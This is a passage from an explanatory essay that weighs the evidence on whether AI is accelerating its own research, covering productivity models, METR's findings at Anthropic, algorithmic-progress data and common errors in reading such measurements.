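Thorstad also expects ideas for improving AI to get harder to find, as in most other fields. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. For computing, he cites the 18-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues measured in the chip industry's research productivity.

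However, a fall in research productivity shows only that φ is below 1, while acceleration requires φ + λ to be above 1. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. By that measure r was about 5, in the same industry that Thorstad uses to show diminishing returns. US crop yields, by contrast, didn't quite double in forty years, while research effort doubled between 2.6 and 4.6 times, so r was only 0.2 to 0.3. Research productivity fell in both fields, so we can't use falling productivity to determine which of them AI software resembles.

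Thorstad answers the chip example well by pointing out that more transistors don't make a computer proportionately more intelligent. He asks what it could mean for machines to have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much each gain adds to research, which is the link Cunningham and colleagues find hardest to measure.

Thorstad's argument is strongest against forecasts of unlimited growth. Forecasts of a shorter acceleration need much less evidence. If r stayed above 1 for only five doublings, machines would fall far short of the singularity he has in mind, but their software would still be 32 times as efficient.

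### What measurements of AI progress show

By November 2026, the best evidence came from inside one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

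Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain. By that estimate, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. AI mostly assisted human researchers rather than working by itself.

The result could look larger than it is because the scores cover well-defined tasks that are easy to grade, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR saw no major bottleneck for the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings as a sign that machines could be less than a year from doing all of AI research.

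METR's findings are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. They don't show that the speedup would continue without more staff and chips, since Anthropic's were not held fixed. The evidence for that would be stronger if the pace of research kept rising from one model to the next after staff and chips stopped growing, or rose by more than their growth could explain.

The sixfold yearly gain that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated is consistent with steady progress, so it isn't evidence that progress is speeding up. To support acceleration, the same method would have to give a higher figure for later years, again after allowing for the growth in research effort.

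In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. The evidence includes models that predict text about equally well but differ greatly in ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after basic training, but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same prediction error, but scored 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning after basic training accounted for much of the difference.

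This makes a loop on fixed hardware more plausible, because large gains evidently don't require ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab may be able to train its final model with little computing power only because it first ran thousands of experiments to find out how. His figures would be evidence of acceleration if they showed algorithmic progress speeding up while the computing power used for experiments stayed the same.

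The gains from reinforcement learning may also reflect a new method with many easy improvements left to find. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when almost all of its progress came from later stages of training. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

So far, AI agents have done much worse when working alone. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further percent. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, and the other four did worse. The agents were cost-effective for small improvements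 but fell behind people as the budget grew. If newer models kept up with people at much larger budgets, that would be direct evidence that machines can supply the research effort the self-improvement loop needs.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat one burst of gains as a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year when a new AI model quadruples a lab's research effort, which then stays at that level. If λ is 0.5, the rate of progress doubles at first. If φ is 0.3, the rate falls back to its old level after about eight months, by which time efficiency has grown only 2.7-fold.

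Bursts also end when AI improves only one part of the process. If a lab's programs use half of the chips' theoretical capacity, perfect programming can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will help most with improvements that a computer can test easily.

Other errors come from confusing things that are easy to measure with the loop itself:

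- **Full automation is not the same as acceleration.** People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both, as METR (2026) points out. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it means a system that designs and develops its own successor without help. A company could reach that point with r at 0.7, and its progress would jump and then slow down.
- **A faster worker is not an equally faster lab.** In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff using its best internal model put their own productivity at 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast as before.
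- **A short trend is weak evidence.** The three-month doubling time in *TasteVal* rests on models from less than a year, and its interval runs from 1.7 to 5 months.
- **Progress on tests may not carry over to other work.** AI could accelerate at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to grade.
- **An r below 1 rules out acceleration only if hardware stays fixed.** Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. That wider loop could accelerate even if software alone would not, but each cycle would have to wait for factories, power stations and data centres.
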